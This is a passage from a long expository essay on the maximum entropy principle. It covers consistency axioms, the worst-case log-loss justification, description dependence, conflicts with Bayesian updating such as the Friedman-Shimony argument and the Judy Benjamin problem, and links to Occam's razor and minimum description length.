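One way to recover Shannon's entropy is to defend the stronger reading of independence explicitly. In earlier work, the physicist Ariel Caticha had adopted the axiom that systems treated as independent in the starting distribution should stay independent unless new information indicates a connection between them. This axiom singles out the logarithmic form, and its motive is to change a belief only when the evidence requires it. In the example of the two coins, a uniform distribution over the four joint results already makes them independent, and the sum-of-squares rule then introduces a connection that nobody has observed.

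Critics answer that the uniform distribution was meant to represent ignorance, including ignorance about whether the coins are connected. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) argues that if systems may depend on each other, Shannon's entropy is no longer maximally noncommittal, because it assumes they are independent when there is no information about whether they are.

Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, tried to avoid this dispute with a weaker axiom. It covers only systems already known to be independent, and it restricts the search to joint distributions that keep them independent. Every member of Uffink's family satisfies this axiom for a fixed s, because U_s of an independent pair is the product of the two separate values, and maximising the product is the same as maximising each factor. But suppose a system on Earth required one value of s and a system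 in a distant galaxy required another. A joint analysis uses a single s, which would have to equal both values. Caticha and Giffin conclude that s must be the same for every system.

They turn to experience to find the value of s. They argue that statistical mechanics is inference with s = 1, and that it succeeds without known exception for systems in or near thermal equilibrium. They then rule out every other value as a general tool for updating probabilities. The argument is therefore partly empirical, because they use consistency to establish that s is universal but rely on the record of physics for its value. Anyone who doubts that a single rule must serve for every problem can also reject the claim that s is universal.

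Jizba and Korbel offer physical cases against s = 1. In one, all that is known about a pair of quantum bits is the average of a certain joint measurement. For some values of that average, maximising Shannon's entropy predicts entanglement, a specifically quantum kind of correlation, even though a state without entanglement fits the same average. Choosing s = 2 or higher avoids the false prediction. The example is a problem for a rule that is supposed to assume as little as possible. It is less clear that it shows a failure of the independence axiom, because a joint measurement does not provide separate information about each quantum bit.

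Physicists still disagree about this. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) sides with Shore and Johnson. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) advises practitioners to drop Shannon's form for strongly correlated systems. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) holds that Shore and Johnson's axioms allow Uffink's whole family, and that Shannon's entropy is the only solution if independence is also assumed. Korbel considers that assumption appropriate when independence is part of the information supplied, but not when it is simply not mentioned.

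Uffink seems to be right about the proof, but it is less clear that his family of rules gives a better default. Any joint distribution for the two coins implies some rate of disagreement. Independence implies 42%, s = 2 implies 50%, and s = ½ implies about 39%. The facts about each coin separately give no reason to prefer a positive connection, a negative one or none, so a critic who abandons independence needs further evidence to choose s. Without such evidence, independence is a reasonable convention, though logic doesn't require it.

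Other lists of axioms also lead to maximum entropy. In *Common sense and maximum entropy*, Paris (1998) reviews several such results and argues that a single common-sense principle is enough, though only within a "rather narrow context". As with Shore and Johnson's argument, the conclusion is only as secure as the axioms, so it will persuade readers who find them obvious.

### Protection against the worst case

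The third argument is about worst-case prediction and doesn't depend on which distribution is true or typical. A forecaster knows only that the true distribution meets certain expected-value constraints. The forecaster announces a distribution q and is scored by its average log loss under the true distribution. The goal is to choose the q that minimizes the largest possible average loss across all distributions that meet the constraints.

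The answer is the maximum entropy distribution, p*. Flemming Topsøe published the result in 1979, and *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a short proof. The proof starts from the fact used to prove that p* is unique: the average of −log p*(x) depends only on the expected values of the features, which are the same for every allowed distribution. So p* has the same average loss, H(p*), whichever allowed distribution is true.

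Suppose the forecaster announces some other distribution q. If the true distribution is p*, the average loss is H(p*) + D(p*‖q), which is greater than H(p*). The worst-case loss for q is at least this large, so every alternative to p* has a higher worst-case loss than p* does.

For a die that averages 4.5, the maximum entropy forecast has an average log loss of 1.614 nats per throw, whatever the exact probabilities of the faces. A forecast that rules out ones and twos has an infinite loss if either comes up.

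Grünwald and Dawid describe this as a game between the forecaster and Nature, in which Nature picks the true distribution to maximize the forecaster's loss. If the forecaster could see Nature's choice p, the best forecast would be p itself, with a loss of H(p). Nature would then maximize the loss by choosing the allowed distribution with the highest entropy. Both players end up choosing p*. A related result holds for sequential decisions, where the forecaster predicts each action in turn.

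Log loss also measures the length of a message. Suppose someone wants to record die rolls in binary, using short codewords for common faces and long ones for rare faces, with no codeword forming the start of another. An efficient code designed for the distribution q uses about −log₂ q(x) binary digits, or bits, for outcome x. (Codewords have whole-number lengths, but encoding many rolls together makes the rounding negligible.) A code designed for p* uses an average of 2.33 bits per roll for every die that averages 4.5, while a code that treats all six faces alike uses 2.58. Any other code averages more than 2.33 bits for at least one allowed die. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) also uses the worst-case result to connect maximum entropy to minimum description length, a formal version of Occam's razor.

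The same paper, from 2000, works through a betting version. A gambler bets repeatedly on a die at fair odds, so a winning stake pays six times its value. On every throw, the gambler divides all their money, including past winnings, among the six faces. The long-run growth rate is log 6 minus the average log loss of the stakes, with the share staked on each face treated as its forecast probability. Dividing the money according to p* therefore guarantees a growth rate of 1.792 − 1.614 = 0.178 nats, or about 19.5% per throw, as long as the die averages 4.5. No other division guarantees as much. The gambler may still lose money on a single throw, because the guarantee concerns growth over many throws.

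The mathematician Peter Doyle independently arrived at a similar game. In *Why maximize entropy?* (Doyle 1982), a player guesses the true distribution before God chooses it. The player receives log(q/u), where q is the probability the guess gave to the actual outcome and u is that outcome's probability under the uniform distribution. Guessing the uniform distribution earns nothing, while guessing p* earns an average of 0.178 per throw for the die, whatever God chooses.

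Doyle worried that the game might be rigged to produce the answer he wanted, since any point is the maximum of some function. Two days later he added a better defence of the logarithm, which he credited to the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz. When the constraints leave only one possible distribution, a player should do best by naming it, and the logarithm is roughly the only payment with this property. This holds when there are three or more outcomes and the payment depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If the payment can also depend on the other probabilities, other formulas reward honesty too.

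### What the guarantee requires

A common alternative is the Brier score, or quadratic loss. It assigns 1 to the face that came up and 0 to every other face, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. Grünwald and Dawid show that the worst-case result holds for many loss functions, each with its own version of entropy. For quadratic loss, that entropy is 1 − Σp(x)². Maximising it minimises the sum of squared probabilities, so the cautious forecast is the s = 2 member of Uffink's family.

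The table gives the worst average loss of four forecasts over all dice that average 4.5:

| Forecast | Worst log loss (nats) | Worst quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 1.792 | 0.833 |
| Only 3 to 6, equally likely | infinite | 0.938 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.614 | 0.823 |
| s = 2, rising in equal steps | 1.942 | 0.776 |

The s = 2 forecast does best under quadratic loss but does worse than the fair-die forecast under log loss. The worst-case argument therefore supports Shannon's entropy only for people with a reason to care about log loss, such as gamblers who reinvest and code designers. The argument also gives a practical meaning to the choice of s, which the consistency axioms left open. For this problem, s = 2 suits a forecaster who faces a quadratic penalty.

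The constraints must also be true. If the die in fact averages 4.0, the forecast based on 4.5 loses 1.799 nats per throw, slightly more than the fair-die forecast does. If it averages 3.5, the loss is 1.985. The stated averages often come from small samples, whose averages rarely match the true ones exactly.

A more technical condition is that mixing any two allowed distributions must give another allowed distribution. Expected-value constraints always satisfy this, but other information may not. Suppose we know only that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the principle gives no unique answer. Forecasting either one loses 2.083 nats on average if the other is true. The safest forecast is 50–50, which loses 0.693 nats either way but is not one of the two allowed distributions.

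Even when all the conditions hold, it is debatable whether one should plan for the worst case, because nature isn't an opponent and caution can increase the loss. If a die shows only fours and fives, equally often, someone who correctly suspected this would lose 0.693 nats per throw. The maximum entropy forecaster would lose 1.614, because worst-case planning ignores plausible suspicions that fall short of certain knowledge. A person with useful but uncertain background knowledge might reasonably accept a larger worst-case loss to reduce the expected loss.

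Grünwald and Dawid call their position on this "philosophically neutral" and describe their aim as mathematical unification. They write that people who already accept worst-case reasoning may see the theorem as a justification for maximum entropy, but that all such reasoning has its own problems. They also warn that the conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating remains.

Grünwald suggests treating the maximum entropy distribution primarily as a strategy for this particular game rather than a guess at the truth. It can be wrong and still be useful for some predictions, though quite unreliable for others. The gambler who spreads money over all six faces according to p* has a guaranteed rate of growth. But someone who uses its figure of 0.347 to price a single bet on a six has no such guarantee, because a die that averages 4.5 could show a six with any probability from 0 to 0.7.

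## Objections: dependence on description and conflict with Bayesian updating

The three arguments for the principle all start from a fixed list of possible outcomes, but the distribution it selects can change with how those outcomes are listed. A separate objection is that maximising entropy conflicts with the usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. Both objections challenge the idea that one distribution is the least committal.

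### Two descriptions of the same ignorance

Grünwald gives an example in which a quantity can be 1, 2 or 3, and we know nothing else about it. Mr X lists the three outcomes, maximises entropy and gives each a probability of 1/3. Mrs Y can tell only whether the outcome is 1 or something else, so her list has two entries, and she gives 1 a probability of 1/2. They follow the same rule with the same lack of information but assign different probabilities to the same outcome.

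Each distribution also looks committal on the other person's list, because its entropy there is below the maximum. Mr X gives Mrs Y's two outcomes probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.637 nats, compared with a maximum of 0.693. Mrs Y's answer allows at most 1.040 nats over Mr X's three outcomes, compared with a maximum of 1.099.

The problem is worse for continuous quantities, because there is no list of outcomes to start from. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides of up to 10 centimetres. If we spread probability evenly over the length of the side, tiles with sides under 5 centimetres get half of it. If we spread it evenly over the area, which ranges up to 100 square centimetres, the same tiles get only a quarter. This kind of conflict is usually called Bertrand's paradox.

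The standard reply is that the problem often comes with a natural measure, which weights each outcome according to how many basic possibilities it contains. These weights play the same role as the starting distribution q₀. If Mrs Y gives "2 or 3" twice the weight of 1, she gets 1/3, as Mr X does. Grünwald shows that, in general, people who agree on a measure and translate it correctly get the same answers in any description that can still express the constraints. He sees no problem for a die, because the symmetry of the cube makes the six faces the obvious basic outcomes.

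A natural measure is harder to find for routes across a city, because no symmetry determines which map we should use to count them. If a map shows two routes and we know nothing else, each gets probability 1/2. If a more detailed map shows that the second route has a variant around the other side of a park, there are three routes, and the first gets 1/3.

### Safe and unsafe predictions

For such cases, Grünwald grades predictions by how far we can trust the maximum entropy distribution to make them. The safest predictions are the same under every distribution the constraints allow. If a die averages 4.5 and a bet pays one pound per spot, the expected payment is £4.50, even if the maximum entropy distribution gives every face the wrong probability. The gambler's guaranteed growth rate is safe for the same reason. A prediction is safe in this way only if the predicted quantity is a constant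 plus a weighted sum of the constrained features, at least on the outcomes the constraints leave possible. Most of these predictions are fairly trivial, since we could have made them without maximising entropy.

Grünwald calls a weaker grade of predictions well-defined. These may be wrong, but they don't depend on the description, because every measure we consider acceptable gives the same number. He is willing to use them as inductive guesses. He ranks predictions that are right on average over some coarser grouping of the cases above these but below the stronger grade. He calls all other predictions ill-defined and advises against making them.

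If we know so little that every measure is acceptable, each prediction is either guaranteed or arbitrary. To recover some middle ground, Grünwald proposes treating the possible values of the constrained feature as the basic outcomes and giving them equal weight. Predictions then stay the same under finer descriptions, as long as they concern only what the feature's value determines. For example, if the feature is the total of two dice, we can predict how often the total exceeds ten, but not how often the first die shows a six.

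This makes the answer stable but not necessarily accurate. In the example of two ordinary dice whose total averages 9, giving equal weight to the eleven totals nearly doubled the probability of a 12. We could see the mistake because we know how dice produce totals. Grünwald intends his procedure for cases where we lack such knowledge, and in those cases we couldn't tell how far off it was.

### Friedman and Shimony's argument

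Bayesians learn from evidence by conditioning, which means ruling out the possibilities that the evidence contradicts and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Today's probability for an event must therefore equal the average of the probabilities it could have after tomorrow's evidence, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is. For example, if every report we might receive would lower the probability of rain, our current probability is too high.

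In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that the maximum entropy principle violates this requirement. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, restates the argument for a physical system with n energy levels, but a three-sided die is easier to follow. With no information, the principle gives each face 1/3. Suppose a friend is now going to throw the die a great many times and report the average. The new distribution will be proportional to exp(θx), and dividing top and bottom by exp(2θ) gives the probability of a two as

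p(2) = 1 / [exp(−θ) + 1 + exp(θ)]

The two exponentials add up to 2 when θ is zero and to more than 2 otherwise. So if the friend reports an average of 2, a two keeps its probability of 1/3, and any other report lowers it. A report of 2.5 gives the three faces probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, and a report of 1.5 gives the same numbers in reverse order. Since no report can raise the probability of a two, its possible values after the report can average 1/3 only if we are certain in advance that the friend will report 2, even though we started out knowing nothing about the die. In the physical version, somebody who knows only the system's energy levels has to be certain that its surroundings are infinitely hot.

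Making the report vaguer does not help much. If the friend says only that the average lies between two limits, the principle gives the uniform distribution when the limits include 2. Otherwise it gives the same distribution as if the friend had reported the limit nearer to 2 as the exact average. As Friedman points out, we would then have to be certain that the limits will include 2.

The first version of the argument needed an outcome exactly at the average, and an ordinary die has no face with 3.5 spots. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed this condition with a short proof. Take the probability exp(θx)/Z(θ), average it over all the reports we might receive, and call the result g(x). An exponential curves upwards unless θ is zero, so g curves upwards too, unless we are certain that θ is zero. A curve that always bends upwards can take the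 same value at two points but not at three. But with n outcomes, g has to equal 1/n at every one of them, so with three or more outcomes we must be certain that θ is zero. (With two outcomes there is no conflict, because the average already determines both probabilities.)

### Attempts to accept the conclusion

Some of Jaynes's defenders, including Hobson, thought the certainty was harmless. Hobson held that a prediction can be certain relative to the data and still turn out wrong if the data leave out something important. In a comment, Shimony replied by asking where a die's centre of mass might be. If all we know is that the object is a cube with the usual spots, the centre of mass could be anywhere inside it, and moving it towards one face favours the opposite face. To be certain of an average of 3.5, we would have to give zero probability to a large part of the die's volume, which is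 strange for a rule meant to reflect ignorance.

Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, took the result as evidence that the principle agrees with Bayes's rule. They argued that "I have no reason to prefer any outcome" and "the expected value is the middle one" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman answered that the two statements are equivalent only to someone who already accepts the principle. The first means that we lack information, while the second, as Jaynes uses it, means that we have enough to fix the average. Friedman seems right, since someone who has thrown a die ten thousand times and found an average of 2 has learned something about it.

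A Bayesian can avoid the difficulty by assigning probabilities to the chances themselves. Suppose we consider every set of chances for the three faces equally probable before the report. A reported average of 2.5 means that the chance of a three exceeds the chance of a one by 0.5, so the chance of a one must lie between 0 and 0.25. All the values in that range are still equally probable, and averaging over them gives one, two and three probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8.

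These numbers are close to the maximum entropy ones, but with this method the probability of a two can go up as well as down. It rises to 1/2 if the reported average is 2, falls towards zero as the average approaches 1 or 3, and averages exactly 1/3 over all the reports we might receive.

### Judy Benjamin

In 1986 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld extended Friedman and Shimony's objection to cover relative entropy when the news changes the odds between two events. The best-known case of this kind comes from van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981). Judy Benjamin, the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*, is lost during a war game between her own Blue Army and the Red Army. Each army's territory has a headquarters area and a second area, and she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Before her radio goes dead, an officer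 tells her that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its headquarters area.

Most people think that Judy has learned nothing about whether she is in Red or Blue territory, so Blue should stay at 1/2. Minimising relative entropy gives another answer:

| | Before | Intuitive answer | Minimum relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red headquarters area | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.351 |
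| Red second area | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Blue territory | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.533 |

This happens because the relative entropy of Judy's new distribution with respect to her old one is the sum of two terms. The first comes from changing the split between Red and Blue. The second comes from rearranging probability inside Red territory, and for odds of 3 to 1 it equals 0.131 nats times the new probability of Red. Judy can therefore lower the total by making Red a little less probable. The total is smallest when the odds of Blue against Red have grown by a factor of exp(0.131), or 1.14.

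Rearranging the probabilities within Red adds no relative entropy only if the officer repeats what Judy already believed, so any other figure, high or low, raises the probability of Blue. If the officer says 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue rises to about 0.58, and it approaches 2/3 as the officer's figure approaches 1. Van Fraassen speculated that Judy was indulging in wishful thinking. As with the die, the difficulty is that if she knows such a message is coming, she can predict before the officer speaks that Blue will become more probable. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, call this kind of predictable updating deceptive and work out conditions under which it occurs. They also offer an interpretation of Jaynes under which his own use of the method avoids the problem.

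### Is the intuitive answer any better?

Peter Williams, who had defended the method in print, pointed out a problem with leaving the probability of Blue at 1/2. Suppose the officer says that the probability of the headquarters area, given that Judy is in Red, is 1. Judy then seems to have learned that she is not in Red's second area. Three of her four equally probable areas remain, and two of them are Blue, so conditioning gives Blue a probability of 2/3. If her answer should change smoothly with the officer's figure, the probability of Blue must rise above 1/2 before that figure reaches 1. Van Fraassen added this point in a footnote as a possible start to a justification for the rule.

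A counting argument also raises the probability of Blue. If we divide the map into very many equal cells, we can consider every set of cells in which those from Red headquarters outnumber those from Red's second area by exactly three to one. If all such sets are equally probable, a typical one contains half of the Blue cells but only about 41% of the Red ones, because there are more ways to satisfy the condition with fewer Red cells. Blue then makes up about 55% of the set. This gives some support for the direction of the change, though not for the figure of 0.533, and it depends on treating all those sets as equally probable, which Judy has no particular reason to do.

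In *Probability Update*, first presented in 1997, Grove and Halpern (2013) get the intuitive answer from ordinary conditioning. They take the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, whereas van Fraassen took it as an instruction about what Judy should believe. Judy starts with a uniform distribution over all the ways headquarters might divide its probability among the four areas. She assumes that the officer would have sent a message of this form whatever he believed, and she trusts headquarters, so her own probabilities are the averages of those it might hold. The way headquarters divides its probability between Red and Blue is then independent of the way it divides Red's share between the two halves of Red, so Blue stays at 1/2 whatever figure the officer gives.

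This also answers Williams. "Headquarters puts the probability extremely close to 1" is about somebody's opinion, and conditioning on it is different from learning that one area is impossible. Grove and Halpern admit that their assumptions are not the only reasonable ones. Their uniform distribution also depends on the description, because it would change if Judy started from the squares of the probabilities. They conclude that no mechanical rule is likely to replace thinking about where a message came from.

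Another way to keep Blue at 1/2 is to change the measure of distance. Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, defend an updating rule that corresponds to minimising relative entropy with the two distributions in the opposite order. Blue then stays at 1/2 for any odds short of certainty. Certainty is a problem because relative entropy in this direction is infinite whenever the new distribution gives zero probability to something that previously had positive probability.

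Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, accepts the increase and reinterprets it. On this account, Judy is charitably assuming that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant, rather than trying to stay as uncertain as possible. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, had already replied to this idea and given a different account of what the rule implicitly assumes. But if the rule needs any such assumption, it loses part of its original appeal. Jaynes presented the maximum entropy distribution as adding nothing to the stated information, and a belief about how complete the officer's report is would be an addition.

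### Four kinds of constraint

Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, argues that the paradoxes come from misusing the method. The same formula, "the expected value of f is F", can stand for four different states of knowledge:

| | We know the value F | We don't know F |
|---|---|---|
| **We know that f is relevant** | Type A: impose the constraint | Type B: impose it and leave F open |
| **We don't know whether f is relevant** | Type C: impose it, with no guarantee of good predictions | Type D: ignore it |

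A gas in thermal equilibrium at an unknown temperature is an example of type B. We know from physics that the average energy is the quantity that matters, so the distribution has the exponential form, and we can find the missing number later with a thermometer. If we know nothing about a system, not even whether it is in equilibrium, its average energy is of type D.

According to Caticha, Friedman and Shimony treat type D as if it were type B. Before the friend's report, they average over the maximum entropy distributions for all possible values of the mean, which makes the probability of a two less than 1/3. But someone completely ignorant about the die should treat the three faces alike and has no reason to single out the number of spots. If we renumbered the faces so that a different one was in the middle, the same reasoning would make that face less probable instead. Someone who knew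 that the average was the relevant quantity would know something about the die, and would be right to give a two a probability below 1/3 from the start.

This deals with the cases where we know in advance which feature matters. The objection still applies to type C, where a friend reports an average and we do not know whether it is the important fact about the die. Jaynes's own problem resembles this. If we know the report is coming and that we will maximise entropy when it arrives, we can still foresee that a two will become less probable unless the average is exactly 2. Caticha says only that predictions from type C constraints are the best available and may be poor. In a footnote he says the same arguments resolve van Fraassen's case, but he does not work it through.

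Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, still describes relative entropy as the only updating tool that applies universally. The four types suggest a more modest reading, in which the rule can be applied everywhere but how far we should trust the result depends on prior knowledge of which features matter, which the rule doesn't supply.

### A die from a novelty shop

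Maximum entropy and Bayesian updating can disagree even when the reported average is unsurprising. In *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, Neapolitan and Jiang (2014) imagine a three-sided die from a novelty shop, which could be biased in any way. A friend throws it many times and reports an average of 2. Maximum entropy gives each face a chance of 1/3. Neapolitan and Jiang instead treat every set of chances that fits the report as equally probable and average over them, which gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. They find this more natural because the chance of a two could be anything up to 1, while the other two chances cannot exceed 1/2.

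Miller and Soleimani (2015) reply with the counting argument in *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle*. In 1,000 throws, more than 10²⁴ times as many sequences have equal numbers of each face as have the proportions 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. They say that treating all chances as equally probable adds a strong, unsupported assumption, and that their own analysis assumes only that the sequences are equally likely.

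But equally likely sequences again imply a fair die, and there is little reason to expect one from a novelty shop. Like Mr X and Mrs Y, the two sides disagree about which possibilities to treat as equally probable. If 1,000 throws average 2, there must be as many ones as threes, so there are 501 possible sets of counts. Neapolitan and Jiang's method treats these sets as equally probable, while Miller and Soleimani's treats the individual sequences as equally probable.

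Miller and Soleimani also object that equally probable counts are incompatible with the law of large numbers, under which frequencies converge to the true chances. The objection fails when the chances are unknown. The frequencies still converge, but we don't know to what values, and a uniform distribution over the chances makes every set of counts equally probable however many times the friend throws.

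Neapolitan and Jiang recommend deciding case by case. If the die came from a shop known for fair gambling equipment, they think maximising entropy would be reasonable. They represent that kind of confidence with a standard prior equivalent to having already seen each face 50 times. Conditioning this prior on a long-run average gives the last row of the table, which lists the probabilities of a one, a two and a three:

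| | Average of 2 | Average of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 |
| All chances equally probable | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.125, 0.250, 0.625 |
| Confident that the die is fair | 0.332, 0.336, 0.332 | 0.137, 0.226, 0.637 |

A prior that is confident the die is fair leads almost exactly to the maximum entropy answer when the reported average is consistent with a fair die, but not when it indicates a bias. For an average of 2.5, the confident prior gives an answer further from maximum entropy than the uniform prior does. To get the maximum entropy numbers by conditioning, we would need a prior of the form that Porta Mana identified, and being sure that a die is well made doesn't single out that form.

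## Is maximum entropy a form of Occam's razor?

Writers who equate maximum entropy with Occam's razor often give little argument for doing so. Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, write that the principle "formalizes Occam's razor" and add only a footnote with the maxim against multiplying entities beyond necessity. Kolpakov and Rocke (2024), in *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI*, instead try to derive the principle from the razor, using a theorem about the length of computer programs.

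The philosopher Richard Swinburne wrote in 1997 that, other things being equal, the simplest explanation is the one most likely to be true. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls this criterion as imprecise as Occam's own, because it doesn't say what "simple" means. At least four more exact readings are in use:

- Assume nothing that the evidence doesn't force you to assume.
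- Use as few adjustable parameters as possible.
- Choose the theory that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the length of the theory itself.
- Compare theories by the probability they gave the data on average, over all the parameter values they allow. This penalises flexible theories.

Maximum entropy matches the advice about assumptions quite closely. The other three readings are mainly about how to choose the constraints, which the principle doesn't specify.

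### Assuming no more than necessary

Doyle saw an "Occam's razor kind of attitude" behind the maximum entropy principle. He wanted to extract as little as possible from the information supplied and to draw a conclusion only when that information required it, partly because people remember jumping to conclusions and regretting it. On this reading, the unnecessary entities in Occam's razor are regularities that the evidence doesn't require. For example, if we have separate evidence about two coins, the maximum entropy distribution has no connection between them, because the evidence doesn't require one.

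The statistician Harold Jeffreys gave a version of the razor that also treats randomness as the default: "Variation is random until the contrary is shown" (quoted in Fowlie, 2026, *It's all in your head*). He added that scientists should test new parameters one at a time unless they have a specific reason not to. Maximum entropy doesn't include these tests, so anyone who applies it accepts every constraint as stated, even if the value is an accident of a small sample.

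Scientists also use the razor to choose laws that go far beyond their data. In Jeffreys's example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through ten measurements of a falling ball's height, while the simple quadratic law of classical mechanics misses most of them slightly. Jeffreys preferred the quadratic law because it was more likely to predict new measurements correctly. But the law also fixes the ball's height at every other moment, so someone who wanted to assume as little as possible would not adopt it.

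### Counting parameters

With a single constraint on the average roll of a die, the maximum entropy distribution has one parameter, the weight θ. An arbitrary die has five, since the sixth probability follows from the others. The maximum entropy distribution has fewer parameters because there is only one constraint, not because maximising entropy favours few parameters.

Other rules shorten the description just as much. For an average of 4.5, the sum-of-squares rule also needs only one number, the size of the equal steps between the faces' probabilities. A die that shows a one on an eighth of its throws and a five on the rest also averages 4.5. It takes no longer to describe, but its entropy is only 0.377 nats, compared with the maximum of 1.614 for that average.

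The number of parameters also depends on which features we allow. For any distribution q, we can use log q(x) as the only feature. The exponential family with this feature contains q at θ = 1, so every die has a one-parameter description, however irregular it is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the general point that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another.

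Even when everyone agrees on the features, the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how flexible a model is. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* describes an experiment with Fechner's law and Stevens's law, which each use two parameters to relate the physical strength of a stimulus, such as a light, to how strong it seems. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law, with random noise, and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though it was the wrong law, because it can fit more patterns.

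### The shortest description

Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures simplicity by the length of a message. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter message possible. One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001 throughout. A one-line computer program can print it. If the digits instead come from tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it.

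In the simplest version of MDL, the message has two parts, and the best hypothesis H for the data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis's description, and L(D|H) is the length of the data when encoded using the hypothesis. For a probabilistic hypothesis, L(D|H) is the total log loss, −log p(D|H). A more elaborate hypothesis usually increases L(H) and reduces L(D|H). Minimising their sum is a form of Occam's razor, because an extra bit in the hypothesis is justified only if it saves more than one bit in encoding the data.

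*Maximum entropy as a special case of the minimum description length criterion* (Feder, 1986) connected the two principles. *Minimax entropy* (Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the argument that we can apply to the die. Suppose a sender and a receiver know that a record of N throws averages 4.5, and they have to agree on a code, designed for some distribution q, before seeing the record. They average the message length over every record that fits the constraint, weighting each record equally. If f(x) is the share of throws showing x across all these records, the average length per throw is −Σ f(x) log q(x).

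By the counting argument, f approaches the maximum entropy distribution p* as N grows, so the average length per throw approaches

−Σ p*(x) log q(x) = H(p*) + D(p*‖q)

This is smallest when q = p*, so the maximum entropy distribution gives the shortest code on average.

Li and Vitanyi (1997), in *Hypothesis Identification by Minimum Description Length*, reach the same conclusion differently. They describe a record of die throws by stating how many times each face came up, then which of the possible orders occurred. For 1,000 throws, the six counts take about 60 bits, and the order takes up to 2,328 bits if the throws average 4.5. Because the counts take so few bits, the longest message needed is roughly the number of throws times the maximum entropy.

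These results and the link Grünwald draws from the worst-case coding game are correct, but they leave out the part of MDL that most resembles Occam's razor. A receiver who knows the constraint can work out p* without any message, so L(H) is zero. With the constraints fixed, no hypothesis takes longer to describe than another, so there is no trade-off between simplicity and fit. MDL is also normally used to find the best description of a particular sample, whereas Feder's result averages over every sample that would satisfy the constraints.

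### Short laws have low entropy

The difference matters when the sample follows a simple law. Suppose a die alternates between four and five for 1,000 throws. "Alternate four and five, starting with four" describes the whole record in a few words, so a preference for short descriptions favors this law. Its entropy is zero because it predicts every throw with certainty.

How close maximum entropy comes to the law depends on the constraints. The table shows the entropy of the maximum entropy distribution over whole sequences of 1,000 throws as we add more information:

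| Constraints | Maximum entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| The throws average 4.5 | 1,614 |
| Half the throws are fours and half are fives | 693 |
| In addition, no throw repeats the one before | 0.693 |
| In addition, the first throw is a four | 0 |

Given only the frequencies of the faces, the principle treats their order as random, even though the record is perfectly regular. If we add the constraint that no face appears twice in a row, only two sequences remain, one starting with a four and the other with a five. But maximum entropy then yields the law only because we put it in the constraints, and the principle gives no reason to look at repeats.

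This problem also affects the derivation by Kolpakov and Rocke. They prove that when outcomes follow a distribution P, the average length of the shortest program that prints an outcome equals the entropy of P, in bits, plus a constant. They treat maximum entropy as an immediate consequence. But if an outcome is simple when a short program can print it, the theorem implies that a distribution with higher entropy typically produces more complex outcomes. The constant also matters, because it can be as large as the length of a program that computes P. A razor for choosing between hypotheses would have to count that length, which the entropy doesn't include.

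Kolpakov and Rocke also write that machine learning systems that minimise relative entropy are implicitly applying Occam's razor. But if the model is unrestricted, minimising relative entropy on a sample makes the model reproduce the sample, including its chance patterns.

### Choosing between sets of constraints

The preference for high entropy reverses when the constraints can also be chosen. Each set of features has its own maximum entropy distribution, whose entropy equals its average log loss on the sample by the duality with maximum likelihood. The set with the lowest maximum entropy therefore fits the sample best, and the minimax entropy rule is to choose that set. Researchers first used the rule in modeling visual textures, to choose which image features to reproduce.

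Carcamo and colleagues illustrate the rule with three binary variables, which we can picture as switches that are up or down. The first and second switches match 98% of the time, the second and third 12%, and the first and third 13%. With no constraints, all eight combinations are equally likely and the entropy is 2.079 nats. Constraining only how often the first two match lowers it to 1.468. Constraining either of the other two rates alone would leave it above 1.7, so under the rule we choose the first pair if we are allowed one constraint. If we are allowed two, we add how often the second and third switches match, and the entropy falls to 1.136.

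Adding the last pair lowers the entropy only to 1.135. The rule still favours adding it, because an extra constraint can never raise the maximum entropy. Pandey and Dukkipati (2012), in *Minimum Description Length Principle for Maximum Entropy Model Selection*, point out that when one set of features contains another, minimax entropy always favours the larger set. For the Pittsburgh drivers, it would favour adding a 23rd feature, and then a 24th. Carcamo and colleagues note that if any function can serve as a feature, the model with the minimum entropy reproduces the sample exactly.

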